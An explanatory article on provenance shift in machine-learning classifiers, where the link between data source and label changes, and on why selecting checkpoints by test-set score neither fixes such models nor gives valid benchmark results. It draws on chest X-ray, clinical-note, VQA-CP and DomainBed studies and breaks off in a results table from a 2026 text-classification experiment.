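# Why choosing the best checkpoint on test data does not fix models when the link between data source and label changes

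## What is provenance shift, and what does oracle checkpoint selection do?

Provenance shift is a change in how common each label is within each data source between a classifier's training and its use. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a few categories, such as whether a clinical note mentions drug abuse or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The source, or provenance, is where the input came from, such as a hospital, a website or a collection procedure. Developers often pool several sources because a single hospital may have too few labelled records to train on. If one hospital supplied mostly positive examples and another mostly negative ones, a model can score well by recognising the hospital and guessing the label from it, but those guesses go wrong when the hospitals' rates of positive examples change.

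Training a model produces many versions, called checkpoints. In oracle checkpoint selection, someone with access to the test answers (the "oracle") keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the test data. This might help with provenance shift if a model that ends up dependent on the data source was much less dependent on it earlier in training, because selection could then recover that earlier version.

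### Training a classifier and picking a checkpoint

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function L gives each prediction a penalty, small when the prediction f(x) agrees with the true label y and large when it does not. The risk of a model is its expected loss, E[L(f(x), y)], over all the data it might meet. Nobody can compute that, so ERM minimises the average loss over the n examples in hand:

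(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This sum does not distinguish evidence that bears on the label from a feature that only happens to accompany the label in this collection. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training only because of a correlation that may not last, and ERM tends to exploit shortcuts when doing so lowers the average loss.

Each training step slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one step. The last checkpoint is often not the best, because a model trained for too long starts to fit the peculiarities of its training examples. Developers therefore compare checkpoints and settings on a held-out validation set, and use a separate test set only to measure the final choice. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed a typical procedure in *When More is Less*. They trained chest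 X-ray classifiers for at most 20,000 steps, scored each model on validation data every 500 steps, stopped after ten checks without improvement, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score from at most forty candidates.

The validation set is usually a random slice of the same pooled data, so it has the same link between source and label as the training set. A checkpoint that uses this link as a shortcut therefore scores higher on the validation set as well as the training set.

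### What changes and what stays the same

Write X for the input, Y for the label and Z for the source. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, define provenance shift with a small causal graph, X ← Z → Y, in which the source influences both the input and the label. A hospital has its own abbreviations and note templates, which affect X. It also has its own patients and its own way of picking records for the dataset, which affect Y. Provenance shift occurs when the graph stays the same but

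P_train(Y | Z) ≠ P_test(Y | Z),

so that the label frequencies within at least one source differ between training and test. The graph as drawn has no arrow between X and Y, although a note that mentions drug abuse is plainly direct evidence about the label; Tan and colleagues add that link, in one direction or the other, when they derive their results. Their example is a site that at first collects notes deliberately rich in mentions of substance abuse and later sends its ordinary stream of notes. A model trained on the early collection may overestimate substance abuse at that site even if nothing has changed anywhere else.

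Provenance shift differs from three similar problems. *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) describes label shift as a change in the overall frequency of the label, P(Y), while the inputs that go with each label do not change. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. Provenance shift can happen while P(Y) is constant, if one hospital's label rate rises as another's falls. Domain generalisation deals with sources that were absent from training, whereas under provenance shift the training data includes every hospital, and what the model learned about them is part of the problem. The third problem is a change in the mix of sources, P(Z), while each source keeps its own label rate.

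In real deployments, these kinds of shift can occur together. Ding illustrates a severe shift with a table in which two hospitals have positive rates of 10% and 50% in training but 50% and 10% in the test set, while the share of examples from the first hospital grows from 25% to 60%. To isolate provenance shift, an experiment has to hold the other quantities fixed.

### Two hospitals that swap rates

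Suppose two hospitals each contribute 500 notes, of which 80% are positive at hospital A and 20% at hospital B. A model that recognises only the hospital does best by calling every note from A positive and every note from B negative. The two rates then swap, so 20% of the notes from A are positive and 80% of those from B.

| Cell | Notes in training | Notes after the swap | Prediction | Accuracy in the cell |
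|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, hospital A | 400 | 100 | Positive | 100% |
| Negative, hospital A | 100 | 400 | Positive | 0% |
| Positive, hospital B | 100 | 400 | Negative | 0% |
| Negative, hospital B | 400 | 100 | Negative | 100% |

The same model is right on 800 of 1,000 notes (80%) before the swap and on 200 (20%) after it. In both cases, half of the notes are positive and each hospital supplies half of the notes, so anyone who monitored only those totals would see nothing unusual. A test set with the original rates is called in-distribution, and one with the swapped rates is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

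Average loss on the training data favours this shortcut over some reasonably accurate alternatives. Suppose another model reads only the content of the note and is right 75% of the time in every cell. Its training accuracy is lower than the shortcut's 80%, but its accuracy is still 75% after the swap.

Each row of the table is a cell, meaning all the examples that share one label and one source. Worst-group accuracy (WGA), a common measure of robustness, is the lowest accuracy over a stated set of groups. If the groups are the two hospitals, the shortcut model has a WGA of 80% before the swap and 20% after it. If the groups are the four cells, its WGA is zero both before and after, because it gets every negative note from A wrong. Cell-level WGA can therefore expose a pure shortcut before any shift happens, although real models mix the shortcut with genuine evidence and rarely fall to zero.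 A WGA figure means little unless the reader knows which groups it covers.

A last quantity, log α, measures how strongly source and label are associated. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of hospital A's positive rate to hospital B's. Before the swap, the ratio is 80/20 = 4 and log α is about 0.6. After the swap, the ratio is 1/4 and log α is about −0.6. A log α of zero means that the hospitals have equal rates, so knowing the source doesn't help predict the label. The rates here are hypothetical, but Tan and colleagues used the same ratio and the same reversal in their main experiment.

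### A real difference in label rates

The Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC) contains clinical notes labeled for social circumstances such as housing, employment and substance use. The notes come from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and from intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found current or past drug abuse documented in 1,040 of the 2,528 Washington notes (41.1%) and 371 of the 1,877 MIMIC notes (19.8%).

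They think the gap probably reflects how the two sets were built more than any difference in how common drug abuse is at the two places. The corpus builders had chosen 71% of the training notes by active learning, which picks examples for annotation instead of drawing them at random, to raise the number of notes with risk factors such as substance use and homelessness. There is no reason to expect a gap that arose this way to persist when a model reads notes that weren't specially selected.

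Neither source has a positive rate above one half, so a model that knew only the source would call every SHAC note negative. The source does harm here by changing predictions on doubtful notes. Ding and colleagues measured the effect by resampling the notes. They trained on 2,000 notes with positive rates of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, then varied the ratio of the two rates in test sets of 500. The score of a logistic regression on the words in each note fell from 0.95 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect, as more of the positive notes came from MIMIC. This is a modest loss for a simple model on a fairly easy task.

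### How easily models recognise a source

A difference in rates between sources can do harm only if the model can tell from an ordinary image or note which source it came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this for images. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections then popular in object recognition and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which collection a new image belonged to. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some of this accuracy reflected subject matter, since some collections had more street scenes and others more single objects. They therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even the car pictures differed between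 collections, with more side views in one and more racing cars in another.

The field spent the following decade assembling much larger and more varied collections, partly to reduce this kind of bias. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, all made up of pictures from the internet. After training on a million images from each collection, a modern neural network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a network with about 7,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 72.4%.

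The networks do more than memorise their training images. Liu and He tested this by splitting a single collection at random into three pretend datasets. A network could still memorise the training images when there were few enough of them, but it scored about 33% on new images, no better than chance. The real collections must therefore contain regularities that carry over to unseen images. Blurring the images, adding noise or shrinking them lowered accuracy but left it well above chance, so compression artefacts alone are unlikely to explain the result. It remains largely unclear what the networks pick up, and the human scores suggest that a person looking through the data would miss much of it.

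These experiments trained models to identify the data source. They show that source information is present and easy to extract, which the shortcut requires, but not that a model trained for another purpose will use it.

### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

Better evidence that models use the data source comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 images from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled test images from these two hospitals only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork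 and 1 is perfect.

A network trained on both hospitals could in principle apply that rule. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. The metal tokens that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the image, helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on the pooled test data, 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one, so the two lower scores better measure how well the network detects pneumonia from the lungs.

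To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana University. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The rise is better supported than the fall, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges around its two scores overlap. The fall also may not reflect provenance shift alone, since Indiana supplied no training data.

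Compton and colleagues avoided that complication by testing their pooled models only on hospitals included in the training data. For each of nine diagnostic labels and each pairing of four X-ray collections, they trained one model on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second, then compared the models' worst accuracy across the four hospital-and-label cells. Adding the second hospital lowered the worst accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though the extra images came from the same hospital as half of the test data. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the cells where guessing the label from the hospital is right and fell in the cells where it is wrong. We would expect that pattern if the model used the hospital as a shortcut, but not if it relied on genuine medical evidence.

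A simple linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal representations of a model trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from that model's training. The same representations allowed only 70–80% accuracy on the disease itself.

A source can also be a department within a hospital, so a model built for one hospital can face the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards by looking through the images.

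### From confounding to provenance

The idea is older than the term. In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, as age influences both kidney disease and mortality. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, applied the concept to text classifiers, which aim to predict rather than to establish a cause. One of their examples is a classifier that infers people's health from what they write online, when socioeconomic circumstances affect both the writing and the health. They also examined what happens when the confounder's influence changes between training and use, and tested a correction on three tasks. Landeiro and Culotta (2018) extended this work in *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift*, reporting that accuracy can degrade rapidly under such a change. They used six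 datasets to study both injected and naturally occurring shifts.

In that work the confounder could be any variable. Ding and colleagues narrowed it to the origin of the data and called the result "confounding by provenance". They had noticed the effect in earlier projects that merged clinical text from several places, but first defined it formally in their 2023 paper on SHAC, where they also built a procedure for producing it at different strengths. A companion paper, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), tested whether large pretrained language models would help. It compared classifiers built on representations from one such model, Llama 2, with classifiers that record only which words a note contains. On SHAC, the Llama 2 representations made scores only slightly less sensitive to the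 shift. Ding's dissertation then discussed "provenance shift" alongside other kinds of distribution shift, and Tan and colleagues gave it the graph-based definition above.

### Keeping the best checkpoint

Suppose a training run on the two-hospital data saves two checkpoints. The one from step 500 scores 65% at the original rates and 60% at the swapped rates, while the one from step 5,000 scores 88% and 45%. An ordinary validation set has the original rates, so a developer who relies on it keeps the step 5,000 checkpoint. Oracle checkpoint selection scores every saved checkpoint on the swapped test set and keeps the one that scores highest, which here is the step 500 checkpoint.

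A related practice, oracle hyperparameter selection, uses test scores to choose among finished training runs with different hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. Oracle checkpoint selection uses the same scores to choose among checkpoints from a single run. Someone with the test answers could do both.

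Both procedures only choose among checkpoints that training has already produced, so neither improves a model. In the invented run, no checkpoint scores above 60% once the rates have swapped. Because the oracle picks the checkpoint with the best test score, no other rule for choosing among the same checkpoints can beat it on the same test set and measure. It is not a practical way to select a model, since using the test labels would make a benchmark unfair and a hospital does not have next year's labels. But it can be used to check whether a run contains any model that is robust enough to the shift, and Tan and colleagues used it for that purpose in 2026.

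## Why is a checkpoint chosen by its test score not a valid benchmark result?

A benchmark score should estimate how well a method works on data its developer has not seen. If the developer uses the test labels to choose the checkpoint, the score no longer does that. Tan and colleagues ran such a check themselves, but they describe these "oracle" results as often over-optimistic and compare methods using a selection rule that needs no test labels. This convention comes from research on domain generalisation, where the test source is absent from training and there is no obvious data for choosing a model.

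### The selection methods in DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing domain-generalisation methods under equal conditions. Some earlier papers had not explained how their authors chose hyperparameters, so readers could not rule out the use of test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because every rule rests on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. DomainBed includes three selection rules.

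Training-domain validation holds back 20% of the data from each training source, pools these portions and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data. Under provenance shift this assumption fails, because the held-back notes have the old link between hospital and label and the test data do not.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the arrival of a new source. With three training hospitals, it trains three models for each choice of hyperparameters, each on two hospitals, and tests each model on the hospital left out. It then trains a final model on all three hospitals, using the hyperparameters with the best average accuracy. This method assumes that the hospitals, including the future one, are like draws from a common population. It is poorly suited to provenance shift. With only two hospitals, each trial model would train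 on notes from a single source, so it would have no link between source and label to exploit. Its score could not indicate how heavily a model trained on both hospitals would rely on that link.

Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, chooses the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test distribution. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to 20 queries per algorithm, one for each random hyperparameter setting. They trained every model for the same number of steps and scored only the final checkpoint, so DomainBed's oracle selects hyperparameters but not checkpoints.

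Even with these limits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the oracle is not a valid benchmarking method, because it requires access to the test domain. They ask researchers to label oracle results as such, to state how they limited access to the test data, and never to compare these results with baselines tuned without an oracle. With no limit on access, a researcher could train on the test data. Choosing one of 20 candidates can pass at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the test labels to the model, and ordinary training on those labels could pass far more. In the version published in 2021, they add that they also tried shrinking the oracle's test set instead of limiting the queries, but the results varied too much to use.

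DomainBed still includes oracle selection, which chooses a checkpoint by its test score, because it lets researchers study a promising training method before anyone has found a good selection rule for it.

### Information the developer will not have

A hospital has to choose a checkpoint before the shift happens. In the invented training run described earlier, choosing the step 500 checkpoint over the step 5,000 one gains 15 points if the rates swap but loses 23 if they stay the same. The step 500 checkpoint is a good choice only for someone who knows which shift is coming, and an OOD benchmark is meant to measure performance when nobody knows that.

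If the hospital labels some notes after the shift to pick a checkpoint, it could also retrain the model on those notes, so a fair test would compare checkpoint selection with other methods that use the same new labels.

### Unequal comparisons

If a researcher selects a new method's checkpoints by test score and ERM's by validation score, the new method can score higher even if the two training runs produced identical checkpoints. Even a small advantage can change a ranking. In DomainBed, oracle selection raised ERM's average accuracy by about two points, while no other method beat ERM by more than one point when both used the same selection rule.

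Letting every method choose its checkpoint by test score removes the most obvious unfairness, but some remains. A run with fifty saved checkpoints has more chances of a high score than a run with five. A method whose test accuracy fluctuates during training also benefits more from choosing the highest score, although the fluctuations don't make the model any better to deploy.

### The best of several noisy scores

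Every test score comes from a finite number of examples, so it partly depends on luck. Choosing the highest of several scores tends to favor lucky ones, even when the test data have the right distribution.

Take ten checkpoints that are each right 50% of the time, and test each on its own 100 examples. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore about

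50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 57.7%.

The winning checkpoint is no better than the other nine, and on fresh examples its expected score is 50%. The same calculation for other numbers of checkpoints and test examples gives these expected best scores:

| Independent checkpoints, all 50% accurate | 100 test examples each | 1,000 test examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
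| 50 | 61.2% | 53.6% |

The real bias is smaller because the scores of checkpoints from one run are not independent. The checkpoints are similar and are tested on the same examples, so an easy test set raises all their scores together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the excess for ten checkpoints on 100 examples falls from 7.7 points to 2.4. The excess also tends to shrink when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, since it will usually score highest even without luck.

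A large test set is not always enough to prevent bias from choosing among checkpoints. After the swap in the two-hospital example, only 100 of the 1,000 notes are positive notes from hospital A. If a model is least accurate on that cell, its cell-level worst-group accuracy (WGA) is calculated from only those 100 notes. Taking the lowest of several noisy cell scores also biases WGA downward, which may offset some of the upward bias from checkpoint selection.

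Researchers can remove the upward bias by choosing a model on one part of the shifted data and reporting its score on another. DomainBed does this, using 20% of the test domain for selection and 80% for the final measurement. But the choice still depends on information that a developer would not have, and comparing the result with a baseline tuned without any shifted data would still be unfair.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) made no such split in *HAROOD*, a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data. They used each method's best test result to estimate the most it could achieve within the range of settings they tried. This oracle selection beat training-domain validation by nearly two points, and some of that gap could be luck of the kind calculated above. They report the oracle results separately and state that oracle selection is not valid benchmarking.

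### How tuning on the test set distorted published results

The clearest example comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. The VQA-CP benchmark is a new split of an existing dataset, VQA v2, in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If the answer to most training questions with a certain opening is "yes", the usual answer to such questions in the test set may be "no". The type of question thus plays much the same role as the hospital in provenance shift.

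VQA-CP has no official validation set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that almost all published methods had used the test set for model selection. Only a few researchers had held out a validation set from the training data instead.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues built some deliberately useless methods to find out how much a high score on this test meant. One ignores the image, looks up the question's opening words and draws an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on questions with numerical answers. The best scores among the published methods they listed were 73% and 31%. On held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as in training, the random method scored only 55% and 11%.

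They also trained a real network with a penalty for giving the correct answer when the question was paired with a random image. The penalty discourages the network from guessing the answer from the question alone, and the hyperparameter λ sets its strength. The table shows accuracy on held-out training data and on the VQA-CP test set. The last column covers questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numerical.

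| Penalty | Held-out training data | VQA-CP test, all questions | VQA-CP test, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| λ = 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 46.0% |
| λ = 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 44.2% |

Anyone who tunes the penalty λ on the overall test score picks 12, which gains nearly 17 points and beats the best published method in the paper's comparison (52.0%). But almost all of the gain comes from yes/no and number questions, where a model can score well just by reversing the training frequencies. On the remaining, harder questions the gain is 0.2 points, and accuracy on held-out training data falls by more than ten points. Although the overall test score doesn't show it, a λ of 5 is arguably the better choice, because it gains two points on the harder questions and lowers held-out accuracy by half as much.

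Researchers usually checked ordinary accuracy by retraining their method on VQA v2, but this safeguard also failed. The answers in VQA v2 are more evenly balanced, which leaves less of a pattern to reverse, and the network with λ = 12 lost only 2.7 points. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, using 8,000 held-out training examples for the ordinary test.

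Random answers can beat a trained network on this test, so a model may score best before training or early in it. An early checkpoint chosen by oracle selection may therefore have learned very little, and its high score does not necessarily mean it has avoided a shortcut.

The effect is usually less dramatic. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured it on two image datasets with six domains each, such as sketches and paintings. They trained on three domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the groups. Each time, they compared the highest test accuracy of any hyperparameter setting with the test accuracy of the setting that did best on validation data. The gap ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points when the setting with the highest test accuracy was chosen separately for each test domain. It shrank by 35% to 79% when one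 setting had to be used for all three test domains, because a setting that happens to suit one domain is less likely to suit the others as well.

They therefore recommend testing every model on several domains. They also point out that a formal ban on test-based selection leaves a loophole, since a researcher can use test results to choose which range of hyperparameters to search and then follow the rules within that range. When they reran ten methods with the same network architecture under a revised procedure, one rose from seventh place to second and another fell from third to eighth. These changes can't be attributed to model selection alone, because the revised procedure also replaced the pretrained networks that training started from.

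### What a low best score can establish

A high score under oracle selection is only weak evidence that a model is robust, because it may also reflect luck, a setting that happens to suit one test set, or a trick such as reversing the training frequencies. A low score is stronger evidence against robustness, since no valid selection rule could have picked a higher-scoring checkpoint from the same set.

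A good checkpoint could score poorly by chance, but it is unlikely to score far below its true accuracy. If its true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A score below 60% would be more than five standard errors below the true accuracy.

A negative result applies only to the candidates searched. If a run saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, the search can't establish how good the model was at step 750. Another learning rate, random seed or network might also produce a better model. DomainBed's oracle selected only from final checkpoints, so even if it gave a poor result, a robust model might have existed earlier in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that their oracle can be pessimistic because the limit on queries reduces the number of settings it can cover. Tan and colleagues cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz when acknowledging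 that their own negative findings hold only for the settings they tested.

A low best score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In the invented run, the best checkpoint scores 60% at the swapped rates. Every checkpoint may rely too much on the hospital, or the notes may be so ambiguous that no model could do much better. The score of a model trained on data with no link between hospital and label would help to tell these explanations apart.

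### Choosing a model without test labels

No rule that uses only the training sources can pick the best checkpoint for every possible test distribution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. If two checkpoints disagree about an input, one test domain could consist only of that input with the first checkpoint's answer as the true label, and another could consist only of the same input with the second checkpoint's answer as the true label. The training sources are the same in both cases, so the rule can't tell them apart and can't be certain of choosing correctly in both. A useful rule therefore has to assume some limit on how the test data can differ from the training data.

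Provenance shift can supply such a limit. If only the label rates within each hospital change, each cell still contains the same kind of notes, so a model's accuracy in each cell should stay the same. A developer can then estimate accuracy at any other rates by reweighting the cells of an ordinary validation set. For the pure shortcut model from the earlier example, this calculation would predict the fall from 80% to 20% without any notes from after the swap. Tan and colleagues recommend such a stress test before deployment, over a range of values of log α. A developer who tuned only for an exact reversal, knowing that the benchmark used one, would repeat the mistake made with VQA-CP.

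A simpler rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest WGA on the validation set. This rule selects the model that reads only the note over the pure shortcut when the groups are cells, but it would select the shortcut if the groups were hospitals. Tan and colleagues used validation WGA throughout their comparison of methods. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, retrained the best one with five random seeds, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation WGA from each run.

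This rule is valid, but it requires source labels for the validation data, and Yu and colleagues argue that it should count as oracle selection for any method that claims not to need such labels. It can also be noisy. A validation set of 200 notes at the original rates would contain only 20 positive notes from hospital B, and an accuracy of 75% on 20 notes has a standard error of nearly 10 points. More generally, good validation scores do not guarantee good OOD scores. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which the models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data.

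When the test source is new, cell accuracies from the old sources may not carry over. Researchers in domain generalisation have therefore looked for other signals in the training sources. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) asked whether differences between those sources could help choose hyperparameters. Zaveri first tried scoring settings by both their average and their worst accuracy on left-out sources. Compared with ordinary pooled validation, this lowered accuracy on product reviews by 0.34 points and had no clear effect on a set of images.

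Zaveri then developed a second rule on two image datasets, separate from the data for its final test. These datasets provided eight tasks, each with a different domain left out as the target, and Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 hyperparameter settings in each task. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled validation scores. From these, it picks the setting for which the average accuracy on left-out sources minus the standard deviation across sources is highest, which favours settings that do well consistently. Zaveri fixed the rule before training or testing anything on two further datasets with 14 target domains.

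On those datasets, the new rule beat pooled validation by an average of 0.10 points. The 95% interval ran from −0.69 to +0.96, which allows for a modest benefit or a modest harm. The rule did better on five target domains and worse on nine. In all 14 cases it chose a setting with a higher consistency score on the training sources, as intended, but this usually didn't improve results on the target.

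Pooled validation also did better than its poor theoretical fit might suggest. On the eight development tasks, the setting it chose scored an average of 0.94 points below the best setting, while the median setting scored 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because the best setting's score is the highest of 64 noisy scores. But these tasks involved shifts between image domains, and pooled validation may do much worse when a link between source and label reverses.

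Liu and colleagues studied how to choose a checkpoint within a run. Their rule keeps every checkpoint within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy on the training sources, then ranks these by how trustworthy their predicted probabilities are on the same validation data, using two measures. Calibration error is low if, for example, the model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Negative log-likelihood is low if the model gives high probabilities to the true labels.

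Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 540 runs with 51 checkpoints each, covering five training methods and three image datasets. They developed the rule on one dataset and evaluated it on the 360 runs from the other two. On those runs, the chosen checkpoints had target accuracy 0.21 points higher on average than checkpoints chosen by validation accuracy alone, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to +0.50. The predicted probabilities did improve. Overall calibration error fell by about 4% and negative log-likelihood by about 1%, and both intervals excluded zero. They had not settled how to combine the two measures before they saw these runs, so they treat that part of the rule as exploratory.

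The accuracy filter was essential. On one dataset, selecting by calibration error alone picked the checkpoint from step 0, before any training, in about 95% of runs. Its accuracy on the target was around 2%. An untrained model can be well calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both low.

The same filter would make the rule useless for the invented two-hospital run. At the original rates, the step-500 checkpoint scores 23 points below the step-5,000 checkpoint, so the filter would exclude it however good its probabilities were.

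## What did the 2026 experiment find?

Tan and colleagues trained classifiers by ERM on six text datasets and looked for a checkpoint that did nearly as well after the link between source and label reversed as before. They found none on any dataset and concluded that checkpoint selection does not make ERM robust to provenance shift. Their training curves support this conclusion for the runs they plotted. But the drop in performance ranged from mild to severe, and the search covered only a small share of the models that ERM could have produced.

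The experiment comes from the paper that introduced DeconDTN-Toolkit, published in the proceedings of the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in June 2026. Tan and colleagues built the toolkit on DomainBed and two other benchmark collections. The software is public, so other researchers can repeat or extend the experiment.

### Six datasets with the same reversal

Three of the datasets divide their examples by where the text came from or how the patient entered the hospital. The other three divide them by an attribute, such as the patient's sex. An attribute is not strictly a source, but a model can use it as a shortcut in the same way, so "source" refers to both below.

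| Dataset | What the model predicts | The two sources | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Whether a clinical note documents drug abuse | University of Washington; MIMIC-III | 2,162 |
| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital, from notes of the first 48 hours | Emergency admission; physician referral or normal delivery | 1,697 |
| HateSpeech | Whether a text is hateful | Synthetic texts; posts from a white supremacist forum | 6,996 |
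| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital, from notes of the first 48 hours | Male patients; female patients | 3,681 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence fails to follow from another | Fiction; other genres | 62,120 |
| Civilcomments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Comments that mention Black people; other comments | 8,207 |

Tan and colleagues recreated the two-hospital example with real text from each dataset. In the training and validation sets, about 20% of examples were positive in one source and 80% in the other (a log α of −0.6). The OOD test set swapped these rates (a log α of +0.6). Every set was half positive and drew equally from the two sources, so a large and consistent fall in accuracy must come from the changed link between source and label.

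This design uses up data quickly. Only 371 of SHAC's MIMIC-III notes are positive, and a reversed test set needs many of them, which probably explains why the experiment used fewer than half of the notes in the corpus. HateSpeech had the same shortage. Ding and colleagues counted almost 52,000 labelled texts in its two sources, but only 1,196 hateful ones from the forum. Tan and colleagues used 60% of each sample for training and 20% each for validation and testing, so a test set had about 430 notes for SHAC and 340 for MIMIC-Location.

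### How they trained and selected the models

Tan and colleagues used BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018 and is small by current standards. They fine-tuned it, which means they continued training the pretrained network on each new task. Every training step used 32 examples from each source. This gave the sources equal weight but left their label rates at 20% and 80%, so the model could still use the shortcut.

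For each dataset, Tan and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which discourages large parameters. They then reran the best combination with five random seeds. Each seed also drew a new sample from the dataset, so differences between runs partly reflect which examples were in each sample.

Training lasted at most 500 steps on SHAC, HateSpeech and Civilcomments, 1,000 on the two mortality datasets and 3,000 on MultiNLI. Each run had ten checkpoints and ended early if validation WGA did not improve for three checkpoints in a row.

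WGA here means the lower of the two sources' accuracies, not the lowest accuracy among the four cells. The settings, stopping point and final checkpoint therefore all depended on a measure that can favour the shortcut, as it would in the two-hospital example.

### The training curves

Tan and colleagues plotted WGA against training progress, with separate curves for the in-distribution and OOD test sets. On the three datasets divided by source, in-distribution WGA was high from the start of the curves. OOD WGA rose slowly or fell as training continued, and it never approached in-distribution WGA. The gap also persisted throughout training on the three datasets divided by attribute.

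The gap between the curves is good evidence that the models used the source. If a model's chance of being right depended on an example's label but not on its source, swapping the rates would swap the two sources' accuracies, so the lower accuracy would stay the same. A lasting gap means the model treats examples with the same label differently depending on their source.

Tan and colleagues conclude from these curves that "even with oracle selection, ERM fails to reach a satisfactory solution". They argue that provenance shift calls for deliberate "deconfounding", which means training the network not to use the data source to predict the label.

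They do not say how high a score must be to count as satisfactory. They compare the two curves, but a small gap between them is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful model. A model that answers at random is right half the time in both sources under either set of rates, so it has no gap but is useless. A model that scores 90% before the reversal and 85% after it has a gap, but many users would accept it.

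The paper also shows the oracle result only as curves. It has no table of the best OOD score in each run, so it does not report how much oracle selection would have improved on ordinary checkpoint selection.

### ERM's scores after the reversal

The scores in Tan and colleagues' tables come from the checkpoints with the best validation WGA. An oracle choosing among the same checkpoints would score at least as high on the OOD test set.

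The table below gives the mean and standard deviation of OOD WGA over five seeds. It also includes two versions of the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 here. Pooled AUPRC ranks all the test examples together, while within-source AUPRC ranks each source's examples separately and averages the two results.

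| Dataset | OOD WGA | Pooled AUPRC | Within-source AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 83% ± 3 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
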